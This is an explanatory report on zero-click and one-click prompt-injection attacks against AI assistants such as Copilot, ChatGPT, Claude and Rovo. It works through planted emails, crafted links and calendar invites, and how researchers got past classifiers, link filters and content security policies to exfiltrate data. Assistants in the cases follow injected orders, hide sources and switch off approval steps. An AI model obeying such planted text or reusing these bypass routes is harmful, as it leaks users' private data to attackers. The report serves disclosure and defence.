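# Zero-click and one-click attacks on AI assistants through crafted links and content: the public evidence and how to test for them

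## What counts as a zero-click or one-click attack on an AI assistant?

An AI assistant is a product built on a language model that answers requests and can read its user's data or act for the user. With permission, assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini can search a mailbox, summarise documents, read web pages and change records in other programs. A zero-click attack on an assistant needs no action by the victim beyond, at most, ordinary use of the product. A one-click attack succeeds once the victim opens a single link or presses a single button. The attacker doesn't need the victim's password in either case. Instead, the attacker gets the model to read text they wrote, and the assistant follows instructions in that text using the victim's permissions.

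### How a stranger's text becomes an instruction

A language model takes in one sequence of text and predicts how it continues. Suppose a user asks an assistant what the landlord wrote about the boiler. The product's software starts with the developer's standing instructions, adds the conversation so far and the new question, then searches the mailbox and adds the messages that look relevant. If the model calls a tool, such as a web search or a calendar lookup, the software appends the result and runs the model again. The model is then working from one long document written by several people, possibly including a stranger.

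Developers do label the parts, and they train models to give some parts more weight than others. But the labels are text in the same sequence, and models follow them only through a learned tendency that can fail. By contrast, a programmer can send a database a command and a customer's name through separate channels, so that the database never runs the name as a command. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of an attack on Copilot, draws the same contrast between structured input, which software can check against a fixed format, and free-form language, which has no such format. Ordinary email also contains many requests, and their wording alone doesn't determine whether they are data or instructions to the assistant. If Anna writes "Please send me the figures by Friday", her sentence is data when the user wants a summary, but an instruction when the user has just told the assistant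 to deal with whatever Anna needs.

Prompt injection is text from an attacker that a model treats as instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the chat, usually to make a chatbot break its rules or reveal its developer's instructions. Indirect prompt injection places the text in content that the model reads while working for somebody else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced and named the indirect kind, noting that people had until then assumed the user was the attacker. The paper compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code, and demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion tools and the researchers' own test applications. In one attack, Bing's chat sidebar read a web page where the researchers had hidden instructions from human visitors, and these changed how the model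 behaved.

These demonstrations used models from early 2023 and gave qualitative examples without measuring success rates, so they showed that the attack was possible but little about how often it works. The threat model has still held up well. Greshake and colleagues described text placed on a public page for a search to retrieve, text that an attacker emails directly to an assistant, and text that a user pastes in by mistake. They also warned about assistants that can read email, look up personal data and send email without human involvement.

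### The machinery around the model

Five ordinary pieces of web and office software recur in these attacks, and none of them is a flaw in itself.

Retrieval is the search step that picks documents for the model to read. It usually ranks them by how well they match the question, not by how trustworthy their source is, so a stranger's email about a project can be retrieved alongside a colleague's. A connector is a link the user has authorised between the assistant and another service. For example, OpenAI's connectors join ChatGPT to Gmail or Microsoft 365. Each new connector gives the assistant more to work with, but it may also give outsiders another place to leave text for it to read.

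An assistant's answer usually appears in a browser or an app that formats it. When the answer includes an image, the browser or app automatically requests it from the server that hosts it. The request contains the image's full address, so any text added to the address also reaches the server. Marketers have long used the same technique to learn who opened a newsletter.

The usual defense against this is a content security policy, a web page's list of the sites from which the browser may load images, scripts and other resources. The browser refuses requests to any other site. The policy doesn't cover server-side fetches, which are requests that a company's server makes to an address someone else supplied, as when a chat service visits a link to build a preview of it, because the browser doesn't make them. A listed site that will fetch any address on demand can therefore pass data on to a site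 that the policy would have blocked.

### Entry, authority and exit

In an invented example, Maria's assistant can read her mail and calendar. A stranger emails her about a village bake sale and includes a line telling any AI assistant to look up her next dentist's appointment and display a cake picture from a web address ending in that date. When Maria asks for a summary of her mail, the model reads the message, follows the instruction, checks her calendar and includes the picture in its summary. Her browser loads the picture, which sends the appointment date to the stranger's server, where it is logged.

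The instructions got in through the email, which was the entry. The assistant's access to the calendar was the authority, meaning what it may read or do, and the request for the picture was the exit. The attack needs all three. It fails if the assistant cannot open the calendar while it summarises mail, or if the app does not load pictures from unknown sites. It also fails if the model ignores the added line, but only this safeguard depends on the model's judgement.

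An attack can do harm without sending data out itself. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes a demonstration in which the security firm Zenity planted records in a company's Salesforce customer database. Salesforce's assistant, Einstein, read them and replaced the customers' email addresses with ones at a domain the attacker controlled. The harmful effect was the change to the database, and later email meant for those customers would have gone to the attacker's domain automatically. Salesforce has since fixed the flaw.

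### Four levels of interaction

Maria clicked on nothing, but she did ask for a summary. Whether that makes the attack "zero-click" depends on whose definition one uses.

The term "zero-click" comes from phone spyware, where it strictly meant an attack that required no action from the victim. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found an exploit it named FORCEDENTRY while examining a Saudi activist's phone. The spyware company NSO Group had used it to infect Apple devices through iMessage without the victim opening anything. Citizen Lab's *BLASTPASS* describes a later exploit chain that could compromise an up-to-date iPhone "without any interaction from the victim".

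People who study AI assistants use "zero-click" more loosely. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak, in which one crafted email could make Copilot leak internal data, a zero-click attack. But their threat model assumes that the victim at least occasionally asks Copilot a question, and in their attack flow the leak follows such a question. Zenity presented its Einstein demonstration among its "zero-click and one-click" exploits in August 2025, but it began when a sales representative asked, "What are my latest cases?"

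An attack that requires the user to ask the assistant a question can reasonably be called zero-click, because asking questions is what the product is for, the victim makes no mistake, and no training course could teach people to avoid it. But the attack works only if the user asks about something that brings up the planted text, and a tester who ignores this condition will misjudge how many recipients of a malicious email are exposed. It is clearer to record the interaction level, which is how much the victim must do: nothing, ordinary use of the assistant, one click, or a click plus a confirmation.

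BLASTPASS clearly belongs at the "nothing" level, but it attacked a phone. The nearest candidate among assistants is Ticket2Secret, another Zenity demonstration, in which a ticket in the task tracker Jira could run code in the AI programming tool Cursor. The Decoder reports that this took no user action, but does not explain what made Cursor read the ticket. If a developer had asked Cursor to work through the ticket queue, the attack belongs under ordinary use. Attacks at the "nothing" level are possible in principle, since some assistants process each message as it arrives or run on a schedule.

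EchoLeak requires only ordinary use of the assistant. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), a report for the security firm Varonis, describes a one-click attack of the same name. The victim opened a link to a genuine Microsoft address, and Copilot treated text in the address as a request. This is parameter-to-prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in a web address so that the assistant receives them as if the user had typed them. Microsoft has called links with pre-filled prompts "a practical 1-click attack vector" and notes that most major assistants support them.

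At the last level, the victim must also approve something, for instance by pressing "send" on a prompt that a link has filled in. The closest example is the copy-and-paste exploit that Greshake and colleagues cite, in which a malicious site slipped a prompt into text that a visitor copied. The visitor then had to paste the text into ChatGPT and submit it. The fit is loose because the attack used copied text rather than a link, but it did require a second deliberate act.

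How much the user must do for an attack to work depends on the particular set-up, including small design choices. The same link can need one click if the assistant runs a pre-filled prompt at once, or a click plus a confirmation if it waits for the user. EchoLeak also had a weaker variant in which the victim would have had to click a link in Copilot's answer.

### Why SearchLeak has two severity scores

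The two main scorers gave SearchLeak official severity ratings that contradict each other on how much the victim has to do.

Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the standards agency NIST runs, both scored SearchLeak with version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CVSS turns eight facts about a flaw into a base score from 0 to 10. One of the eight, User Interaction, is "Required" if a user other than the attacker must take some action before the attack can work, and "None" if not. Microsoft's advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), lists Required and a score of 6.5. The NVD chose None, which gave a score of 7.5, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026). The two agreed on the other seven fields.

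The gap between the two scores comes entirely from the CVSS multiplier for user interaction, which is 0.85 for None and 0.62 for Required. The exploitability term is therefore about 3.89 or 2.84. CVSS adds the impact term, about 3.60 for SearchLeak, and rounds the sums of 7.48 and 6.43 up to the next tenth, giving 7.5 and 6.5. The threshold for "high" is 7.0, so choosing None instead of Required raises the flaw's rating from "medium" to "high".

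NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 06/18/2026* (2026) compares the two sets of ratings field by field for 40 Microsoft flaws. Its explanation for NVD's change from Required to None for SearchLeak is "User Interaction not identified". NVD's analysts changed two other flaws in the same comparison from None to Required because they had identified web browsing, link clicking or the handling of a file, so the SearchLeak rating does not mean that NVD regards a click as no interaction.

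More likely, NVD lacked information. Microsoft's public description of SearchLeak is one sentence about command injection, with no mention of a link. According to the change history in CVEFeed's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), NVD added its rating on 8 June 2026, a week before Varonis published the details. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* explains that analysts assume the worst case when a vendor withholds details. The 7.5 is therefore poor evidence that SearchLeak worked without a click, and Taler's account, from the people who built the attack, states clearly that it needed one. NVD's comparison still showed None on 18 June, three days after the details came out. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* stated that NVD's entry also showed 6.5, but NVD's comparison contradicts this.

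EchoLeak's rating, which Genevois Informatique's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces, makes the field look shakier still.

| Flaw and scorer | User Interaction | Base score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft | None | 9.3 | Critical |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft | Required | 6.5 | Medium |
| SearchLeak, NVD | None | 7.5 | High |

Microsoft scored EchoLeak as requiring no user interaction, although the victim had to ask Copilot something. On a literal reading of the definition, that question is an action. Changing the user-interaction field to Required would lower the score to 8.2 under the same formula, making it "high" rather than "critical". EchoLeak would still outscore SearchLeak, because Microsoft also judged that the EchoLeak attack crossed a security boundary and let an attacker alter some data.

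Microsoft's severity labels do not always show whether an attack needs a click. Its classification for AI systems rates prompt injection that steals another user's data as Critical if it needs no interaction and Important if it needs "one or more clicks". Microsoft labelled SearchLeak Critical even though it needs a click. This breaks no rule, because Microsoft treats the classification as a guideline and reserves the right to change it. But a buyer who reads only the label would wrongly assume that SearchLeak needs no interaction.

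Version 4 of CVSS splits the value Required into Passive and Active. CERT/CC's *User Interaction* defines Passive as limited, involuntary interaction and Active as specific, conscious interaction with the attacker's payload. Tenable, a security company, gives a routine login as an example of Passive. Asking Copilot a question also fits Passive well, which would resolve the difficulty in scoring EchoLeak. A click on a crafted link is harder to classify because the victim opens the link on purpose but doesn't know that it carries instructions. A scorer could defend either value, but those who choose Active will give that click the same value as a click followed by a confirmation.

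## How can one click on a link give an assistant orders?

A web address can include parameters, which are named values after a question mark that the site reads when the page loads. Search engines put the search terms there, so people can share a search by copying its address. In the same way, a link to an AI assistant can contain a complete prompt, which is already in the chat box when someone opens the link.

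A link can save users work by opening an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. In its guide to these links for the programming assistant Claude Code, Anthropic suggests putting one in an incident runbook, the written procedure that engineers follow when a service fails. The engineer on call clicks the link, and Claude Code opens in the right project with a diagnostic question filled in. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes website buttons that use the same kind of link.

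If the assistant submits the prompt in a link as soon as the page loads, without waiting for the user to press Enter, whoever wrote the link has sent the assistant a message in the user's name.

Suppose a stranger sends Maria a link labelled "bake sale rota" whose address contains a prompt for her AI assistant. When she clicks, her browser opens the assistant's genuine website, where she is already logged in, and the site submits the prompt. The model receives the stranger's words where Maria's questions usually appear. The assistant then searches her mail through the connector she authorised months ago, so no login page or consent screen appears.

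Researchers at Zenity Labs compare this with cross-site request forgery, an old attack in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request, such as a bank transfer, to a site where the visitor is logged in. That request does one fixed thing, but an attacker can use a forged prompt to request anything the assistant is able to do, in as many steps as it takes. Zenity's demonstration, AgentForger, used a link to the part of ChatGPT where companies build automated agents, which ran the link's prompt immediately. The prompt created a new agent, attached the accounts the victim had already connected, switched off the approval step for Outlook and set the agent to run every few minutes. OpenAI fixed the flaw in June 2026, four days after Zenity reported it.

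### Why the usual filters miss it

Many defences against prompt injection focus on material the assistant fetches. A product may scan a retrieved email for embedded commands, and its developers may train the model to give such text less weight than the user's own words. A prompt from a link bypasses both measures because the software treats it as the user's message. Even a model that never obeyed commands in a stranger's email would therefore follow the link's instructions.

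The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) traces the problem to the AI system's inability to separate instructions that a user typed from those that arrived in a request. The model has this limitation, but the whole product does not, because the text's origin is certain when the web page reads it from the parameter. That information is lost only when the page passes the text on as an ordinary message. The maker only has to preserve it, whereas with email the maker has to judge whether a sentence is an order.

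Filters for suspicious links fail for a different reason. They mostly check whether a site is known to be malicious or imitates a well-known name. The links in these attacks lead to the real site of Microsoft, OpenAI or Atlassian, and the page that opens contains no malware and asks for no password. Taler notes that phishing protection let the SearchLeak link through because it pointed to a trusted Microsoft domain. A victim who followed the usual advice to check where a link leads would only have been reassured.

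A security team can also inspect the prompt inside the address. Taler recommends looking for web-page markup or instructions to place data in an image address. This would catch crude attacks, but a harmful request in plain English can closely resemble a legitimate one. The prompt may simply tell the assistant to read a page that the attacker controls, and that page can contain the remaining instructions.

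### SearchLeak, stage by stage

SearchLeak shows how a link's prompt can combine with older faults in web software. It targeted the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. That page has a narrower job than general chat, but it can find things in a company's mail, meetings and files, which is what a thief needed.

The search page took a parameter meant for search terms and passed its contents to Copilot's language model, which followed them as instructions. Taler's link contained instructions to find one of the victim's emails, take its title and write an answer containing an image whose address included that title. If the page had only searched for the parameter's text, the link could not have produced such an answer. An attack using a planted email, as in EchoLeak, would also have required the victim to ask a question.

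Microsoft's developers had foreseen that an answer might contain a dangerous image, so their software wrapped the finished answer in a code block, which makes a browser display markup as plain text instead of acting on it. But Copilot streams its answers, displaying words while the model is still producing them, and the software added the code block only at the end. By then the browser had already requested the image. This is a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two events happens first. Wrapping the answer before displaying any of it would have prevented the request.

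The page's content security policy would still have blocked an image request sent straight to the attacker. But it allowed requests to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which has a search-by-image feature that fetches a picture from an address the user supplies. Taler therefore had Copilot write a Bing address that contained the attacker's address and the stolen title. The browser sent its request to Bing, and Bing's server, which the policy did not cover, then requested the attacker's address. The attacker's server recorded the title from that request.

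The search parameter let the attacker's instructions in, and the early image and the detour through Bing together let the data out. Copilot read only what the victim was entitled to read, so an access-control review would have found nothing wrong.

Taler's published walkthrough shows the theft of one email's subject line. That can be serious, since many services put login codes there. An attacker might also take other data, such as meeting notes and salary files, but this is inferred from Copilot's access to the victim's data, and the walkthrough doesn't demonstrate it. The victim would have seen Copilot working for a moment and then perhaps an odd answer, by which time the subject line had already been stolen.

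Microsoft published its record of the flaw on 4 June 2026. It said it had already fully mitigated the problem, customers didn't need to do anything, and it knew of no exploitation. Microsoft did not say in the record which of the three stages it had changed. Fixing any one of them would have stopped this attack, but an attacker could combine any stages left unfixed with a different way in or out.

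### The same fault in other assistants

ChatGPT had the basic fault a year earlier. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) reported that ChatGPT's web page submitted the prompt in a link without asking the user. The advisory gives examples of links that changed ChatGPT's behaviour and saved a memory, but it does not demonstrate data theft. It also describes how a link could tell ChatGPT to summarise a malicious page containing further instructions, so an attacker would no longer have to wait for someone to ask ChatGPT about the page.

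After its first fix failed, OpenAI limited automatic submission in July 2025 using the sec-fetch-site header, which a browser attaches to a request to show where it came from. W3C's draft web standard *Fetch Metadata Request Headers* (2025) defines the possible values. If a page on another site led the user to ChatGPT, the browser sends "cross-site", and the server can hold the prompt back. If the user typed the address or opened a bookmark, the browser sends "none", which a server may treat as a sign of the user's direct intent.

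This compromise is clever, but it has a gap in principle. The standard does not clearly specify what a browser should send when someone clicks a link in a separate program, such as a desktop mail application. Mozilla's bug report *Firefox 90 opens urls from third-party apps with Sec-Fetch-Site* records that Firefox first labelled these links "cross-site" and then switched to "none", as Chrome already did. One participant in the discussion objected that clicking a link in a chat app is no different from clicking it on the chat service's website. The objection seems right for AI assistants, because a message is where an attacker would put the link, and a server that trusts every "none" would trust that link too. Tenable does not describe how OpenAI handles the value, so this is a limit of the method, not a known vulnerability in ChatGPT.

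LayerX, a browser security company, reported in August 2025 that a link could give instructions to the assistant in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, and reach the user's stored memory, mail and calendar. LayerX named the attack CometJacking. In its tests, Perplexity's check on outgoing data did not prevent the theft. Perplexity answered that it could find no security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". That reply is hard to assess fully without Perplexity's reasoning, but LayerX has the better case, because it described working thefts of email and calendar entries and other companies have fixed very similar behaviour in their own products.

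Microsoft's consumer assistant, Copilot Personal, had a safeguard against sending out private data, but it worked only on the first request. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes a link whose prompt ran automatically and told Copilot to fetch a web address containing private information. Copilot usually required a reason before fetching an address, and it could remove sensitive data from the address first. When the researchers had Copilot perform the same fetch twice with a made-up secret, it removed the secret from the first request but not the second.

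Reprompt's link contained only the first instruction, so inspecting it would not have revealed the rest. The attacker's server answered each of Copilot's fetches with another instruction, which could depend on the data it had just received. Copilot sent the user's name, then the location, then a summary of an earlier chat, and the exchange continued even if the victim closed the tab. The design fault was that the safeguard applied only at the start of a task, when it should have covered every outgoing request, whoever or whatever prompted it.

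Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a later-published attack on Copilot. A prompt in a link normally only filled the text box, and the user had to press Enter to run it. If the link also contained an undocumented setting, the prompt ran at once. The most likely explanation is that Microsoft had turned off automatic running for ordinary links but left an old way to trigger it in the software. With that setting, a link could make Copilot read a connected Gmail account and send what it found to an outside address, using its normal ability to fetch web pages. Varonis also found a flaw in Copilot's memory. Microsoft patched CoSnitch on 18 August 2026.

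The researchers learned of the setting from Copilot's answers. They asked how a prompt might run without the user, and the first answer was that it could not. They kept asking why, and the answers grew more technical until one named the setting, describing it as disabled. The researchers built a link with the setting, and the prompt ran. Varonis does not explain how the model had this information. Language models often invent such details, so the evidence that the setting works is the link itself. Still, a maker should not rely on an undocumented setting staying secret when its own assistant may describe it to anyone who asks.

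Rovo, the assistant of the software company Atlassian, was easier to attack, because one click was usually enough and the attacker needed no trick to get past a safeguard. Rovo searches Atlassian's products, such as Jira and the document store Confluence, and companies can connect it to Slack, Microsoft 365 and dozens of other services. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) reports that a link could place instructions in Rovo's chat with no warning, no confirmation and no label showing that the text had come from outside. The attacker didn't need to know which organisation the victim belonged to, because Atlassian's site filled that in. The attacker could then send data out through Rovo's built-in research agent, which can browse the open web over many steps.

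Accounts of RovoBlast are slightly imprecise about whether the link only filled in the prompt or also ran it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* says the parameter "pre-filled" the chat. Varonis uses the same word, but states elsewhere that such parameters run automatically. Both agree that the victim confirmed nothing, so the prompt must have run by itself. Atlassian has fixed the flaw.

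### When the user has to press Enter

Claude.ai, Anthropic's web assistant, did wait for the user to press Enter, but *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* (Luz, 2026) showed that a link could still give it hidden orders. In the attack, which the security company Oasis named Claudy Day, the input box did not display certain web-page tags in the link or any text inside them, but the model still received that text. A user might see a request to summarise the news and press Enter, and Claude would also receive a hidden request to look through past conversations for something sensitive. The data then left through a service that Claude's software environment was allowed to contact.

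This attack requires a click and a confirmation, but the confirmation didn't protect the user because part of the text they were approving was hidden. The hidden part became visible in the conversation only after the user sent the message, too late to prevent the theft. Anthropic had fixed the hidden-text flaw by the time Luz published.

A follow-up attack didn't need the user's confirmation either. Claude Desktop, which runs as a program on the user's computer, opens when someone clicks a claude:// link, much as a mail program opens when someone clicks an email address. Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme* found that the program immediately submitted the prompt in such a link. The chat window also collapsed long messages, so an attacker could begin with a harmless request and hide the rest. Oasis named this attack PromptFiction. If the user had installed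 an extension for working with local files, the hidden part could have no effect until the user asked for code, and then make Claude add a connection to the attacker's computer. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Desktop wait for the user to send the prompt.

| Attack and product | Did the prompt run by itself? | Data reached | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenable's finding, ChatGPT | Yes | No theft shown; could alter answers and memory | Limits on automatic submission, July 2025 |
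| CometJacking, Perplexity Comet | Yes | Mail, calendar, stored memory | Perplexity rejected the report |
| Reprompt, Copilot Personal | Yes | Name, location, past chats | Patched by January 2026 |
| Claudy Day, Claude.ai | No, the user pressed Enter | Past conversations | Hidden text fixed by March 2026 |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise | Yes | Work email; calendar and files within reach | Mitigated by June 2026 |
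| AgentForger, ChatGPT's agent builder | Yes | Outlook and other connected accounts | Fixed June 2026 |
| PromptFiction, Claude Desktop | Yes | Past conversations; local files with an extension | Prompt now waits for the user |
| RovoBlast, Atlassian Rovo | Yes | Jira, Confluence, connected services | Fixed by August 2026 |
| CoSnitch, Copilot Personal | Yes, with an undocumented setting | Connected Gmail; other connected apps within reach | Patched August 2026 |

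The fault tends to return elsewhere in the same company's products. OpenAI restricted automatic submission on ChatGPT's main page in July 2025, but its agent builder was running prompts from links in June 2026. Varonis reported in January 2026 that Reprompt did not affect enterprise customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, but five months later Taler published an attack on the enterprise search page that began the same way. Claude's website required the user to press Enter, while its desktop program did not. Each team seems to have decided for itself what a link could do. To eliminate the problem, a company needs a single rule that covers every page and program that accepts prompts from links, including future ones.

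### Designing the fault out

The most effective rule is to require the user to submit any prompt that arrives through a link. This stops the one-click form of the attack, whatever the prompt contains and however the model behaves. Claude Code follows this rule. According to Anthropic's guide, a link only chooses a folder and fills in the prompt box, and nothing reaches the model until the user presses Enter. For most people, the protection looks well worth one extra keystroke. The rule is harder on people who use links to start an assistant unattended, for example from a script, because they need a separate method that a stranger's link cannot trigger, and building one takes work.

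Pressing Enter counts as consent only if the user can see what they are sending. Luz recommends removing all HTML tags from a link's prompt before it reaches the input box, though the maker would lose some formatting. Long prompts are a harder problem. According to Anthropic's *Open Claude Desktop with a link*, the program accepts roughly 14,000 characters from a link, which is more than 2,000 words, and few people would read that much before sending it. When a prompt exceeds 1,000 characters, Claude Code shows a warning with the character count and an instruction to scroll through the full text. A strict length limit would protect people better but would break some useful links. According to Anthropic's guide, teams can instead store a long prompt as a named file in their own project, so that the link needs to contain only the name. Someone has to maintain the file, but an outsider can no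 longer supply the prompt's text just by writing a link.

The remaining choice is to mark the text as coming from outside and keep treating it as untrusted. Claude Code displays "Prompt from an external link" below the input box until the user sends or clears the prompt. This label has almost no downside, but it mainly helps users who read carefully, and it disappears before the model starts work.

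A stronger defense would restrict what the assistant may do with the prompt after the user sends it. In its advice on Reprompt, Varonis asks makers to apply safety controls to link text throughout the task, including repeated and follow-up requests. Luz suggests requiring the user's approval before the assistant uses any tool on the first prompt. The assistant could then answer a general question from a link straight away but would need approval before opening the mailbox. Claude Desktop already does something similar when a link names a folder. The user must confirm the folder every time, even if they have trusted it before.

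The software has to enforce these restrictions. An instruction to be careful would rely on the same learned tendency that prompt injection defeats. In AgentForger, a prompt could switch off the approval step meant to contain it.

This protection is also the least convenient. An engineer who clicks a runbook link during an outage wants the assistant to start reading logs at once, and every approval adds a delay. Frequent requests also teach people to approve without reading. A maker can reduce the number of requests by exempting links from the company's own runbooks, if it can verify where they came from, or by asking only before the assistant reads private data or contacts an outside address. It must also decide how much of the prompt a user has to rewrite before it counts as their own, since someone who corrects one word near the top may never have seen the instruction at the bottom.

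## How can an email, invitation or shared file take over an assistant?

An attacker doesn't need a link if the victim's assistant already reads content that strangers can send. Anyone who knows an email address can send it a message. Google Calendar can show a stranger's invitation before the calendar's owner has answered it, and a shared document can similarly appear in the recipient's cloud storage. People can ignore unwanted items, but an assistant may read them even if its user never opens them.

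The malicious item can sit in the mailbox for weeks until the user asks the assistant about something else and the retrieval step selects the item as relevant. Engineers call this design, in which the assistant searches for relevant content before answering, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out that a defence that inspects only the user's message will miss the attack, because that message is innocent. The model may also wrongly treat the planted text as reliable because the product's own search retrieved it. In a company with a shared knowledge base, one document can affect everyone whose question retrieves it. An attacker can plant the text without emailing anyone, through a product review or a support ticket, if the company feeds those into the knowledge base.

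### How the attacker gets a message retrieved

Some requests make the assistant read everything in a category. If Maria asks what is on her calendar this week, the assistant reads all of this week's events, so the attacker only has to send an invitation for a date in that week. A request to summarise recent mail works similarly. The security company PromptArmor found that a planted email could exploit this request in Superhuman AI, an email assistant. The assistant sent the contents of dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical ones, to a Google Form the attacker controlled. Superhuman has fixed the flaw.

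Questions about a topic are harder to exploit because the search software has to select the planted message over genuine ones. The software typically converts each item into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It also converts the user's question, then gives the model the few items whose lists are closest to the question's.

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an assistant's search would retrieve hostile text over other documents. The researchers added the text to 11 standard document collections and asked natural questions. Without special preparation, the hostile text was never retrieved. Much earlier research had avoided this problem by having the test user ask for the "latest email" or by putting only one hostile text in the collection. Such experiments measure what happens after retrieval,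 but in a real attack the text might never be retrieved.

The same researchers then showed how to get such a message retrieved. They split it into the instructions and a short prefix used only for retrieval. The attacker looks for a prefix that brings the embedding of the whole message as close as possible to the embedding of the targeted question. Their program tries a batch of random prefixes, uses the embedding service to convert each one, keeps those that score best and generates more like them. It needs no access to the inside of the embedding model or to the victim's documents. About ten tokens, which are words or pieces of words, could be enough, at a cost of as little as 21 cents per targeted question. The method achieved nearly 100% retrieval across the 11 collections and eight embedding models.

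In a full test, the user asked a system of several cooperating agents, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, to summarise mail on a common business subject. In roughly 80% of trials, one planted email made the system send out the user's SSH keys, which let anyone who holds them log in to the user's servers. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so that figure is weak evidence of how often a current model would follow the planted instructions. The retrieval result is more likely to still apply, because it doesn't depend on which model writes the answer. But the attacker must guess roughly what the user will ask and be able to query the embedding model that the product uses.

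The Aim Labs researchers who discovered EchoLeak did not know which embedding model Microsoft 365 Copilot used. According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), they therefore wrote one long email with a section on each of several topics that employees commonly ask about, such as leave or onboarding, and repeated the instructions in every section. Search software often cuts a long document into pieces and gives each piece its own embedding, so a question on any of these topics could retrieve a piece containing the attack. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for various topics, but gives no rate.

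Assistants that search several times before answering give the attacker more chances. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such systems, notes that each search can bring in planted text, which may change what the assistant does next, including which tools it uses.

### EchoLeak and the four safeguards

Aim Labs, then Aim Security's research department, reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. According to the timeline in Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft deployed the full fix on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June. The researchers found a way past all four safeguards Copilot had in the attack's path.

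The first was a classifier, a program trained to recognise prompt injection and keep it away from the model. The researchers' email read like a request to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI or Copilot. The classifier let it through. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic training examples. More examples would probably help, but only up to a point, because ordinary mail also contains many requests.

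The second safeguard was a filter that removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a notation for headings, links and images that has more than one way to write a link. Microsoft's filter recognised the usual form but missed a less common one, so the planted instructions could make Copilot include a link to the attacker's server, with the most sensitive information in the model's context added to the address. This fault is much easier to fix than the first because Markdown has a finite set of forms and a program can check for all of them.

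At this stage EchoLeak was a one-click attack. The user had to ask Copilot a question that retrieved the email and then click the link in the answer. The researchers removed the click by replacing the link with an image, which loads automatically. The filter had the same gap for images.

The third safeguard, the page's content security policy, blocked the image. The researchers searched the policy's list of approved sites for a Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address for them. They first found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing product, but the victim would have had to connect to a SharePoint account and accept the attacker's invitation, which was more work than the original click. They then found a service in Microsoft Teams that did the same job without an invitation, which let the image attack work without a click. SearchLeak used Bing in much the same way a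 year later.

The fourth safeguard was that Copilot cited the documents behind an answer, which might have led the user to the strange email. The email contained an instruction not to mention it, falsely presented as a compliance rule, and Copilot left it out. The design fault is that the model could omit a source. The search software must have had a record of the items it retrieved, and could have listed them whatever the model wrote.

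Ravia writes that the attack could leak anything in the model's context: the chat history, the documents and messages Copilot had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. This is serious, but it doesn't include everything the user can open. Aim Labs knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral worked from public accounts and did not reproduce the attack, so their study analyses it but doesn't independently confirm it. Microsoft's advisory and fix are better evidence that the flaw was real.

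Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application. The developer Simon Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a short commentary with the same title as Aim Labs' report, described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Both descriptions have some merit. Stealing data through a link or image address was already a known technique, but in many earlier demonstrations the user had to direct the assistant to the malicious page or file. EchoLeak only required the user to ask about an ordinary work topic.

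### What "LLM scope violation" means

Aim Labs named the central fault an "LLM scope violation". It occurs when instructions from an untrusted source make the large language model (LLM) use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, an external email determined what Copilot did with the company's internal information.

Ravia compares this to a known problem on Unix computers, where some programs run with an administrator's rights no matter who starts them. If such a program does whatever an ordinary user asks, that user effectively has those rights. In this comparison, Copilot is the program and the email is the ordinary user.

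The term is useful because it draws attention to the flow of information rather than the wording of the email. An attacker can disguise an email to get past a classifier that looks for text resembling an attack. Software could instead check whether outside text has influenced an answer that contains internal data and, if so, restrict where that answer can send requests.

Applying the idea of a scope violation strictly would be awkward, though. Suppose a customer writes to ask what discount the company agreed to last month, and an employee has Copilot draft a reply. The outside email again determines which internal data the model retrieves, but this time the employee wants it to. The employee asked for the reply but did not approve each piece of information in it. A product would be poor at answering mail if it blocked every such case, and open to EchoLeak if it allowed them all. Aim Labs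 sells a product for detecting scope violations, so it had a commercial reason to present them as a distinct problem, but the distinction still seems worth making.

### Calendar invitations that opened windows

EchoLeak read data and sent it out. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed that an attack entering the same way could operate a phone and home equipment. They attacked Google's Gemini on the web and on phones, as well as the Gemini-powered Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. They typically put the instructions in the title of a calendar invitation or the subject line of an email, and the user then asked something like "what are my next events?"

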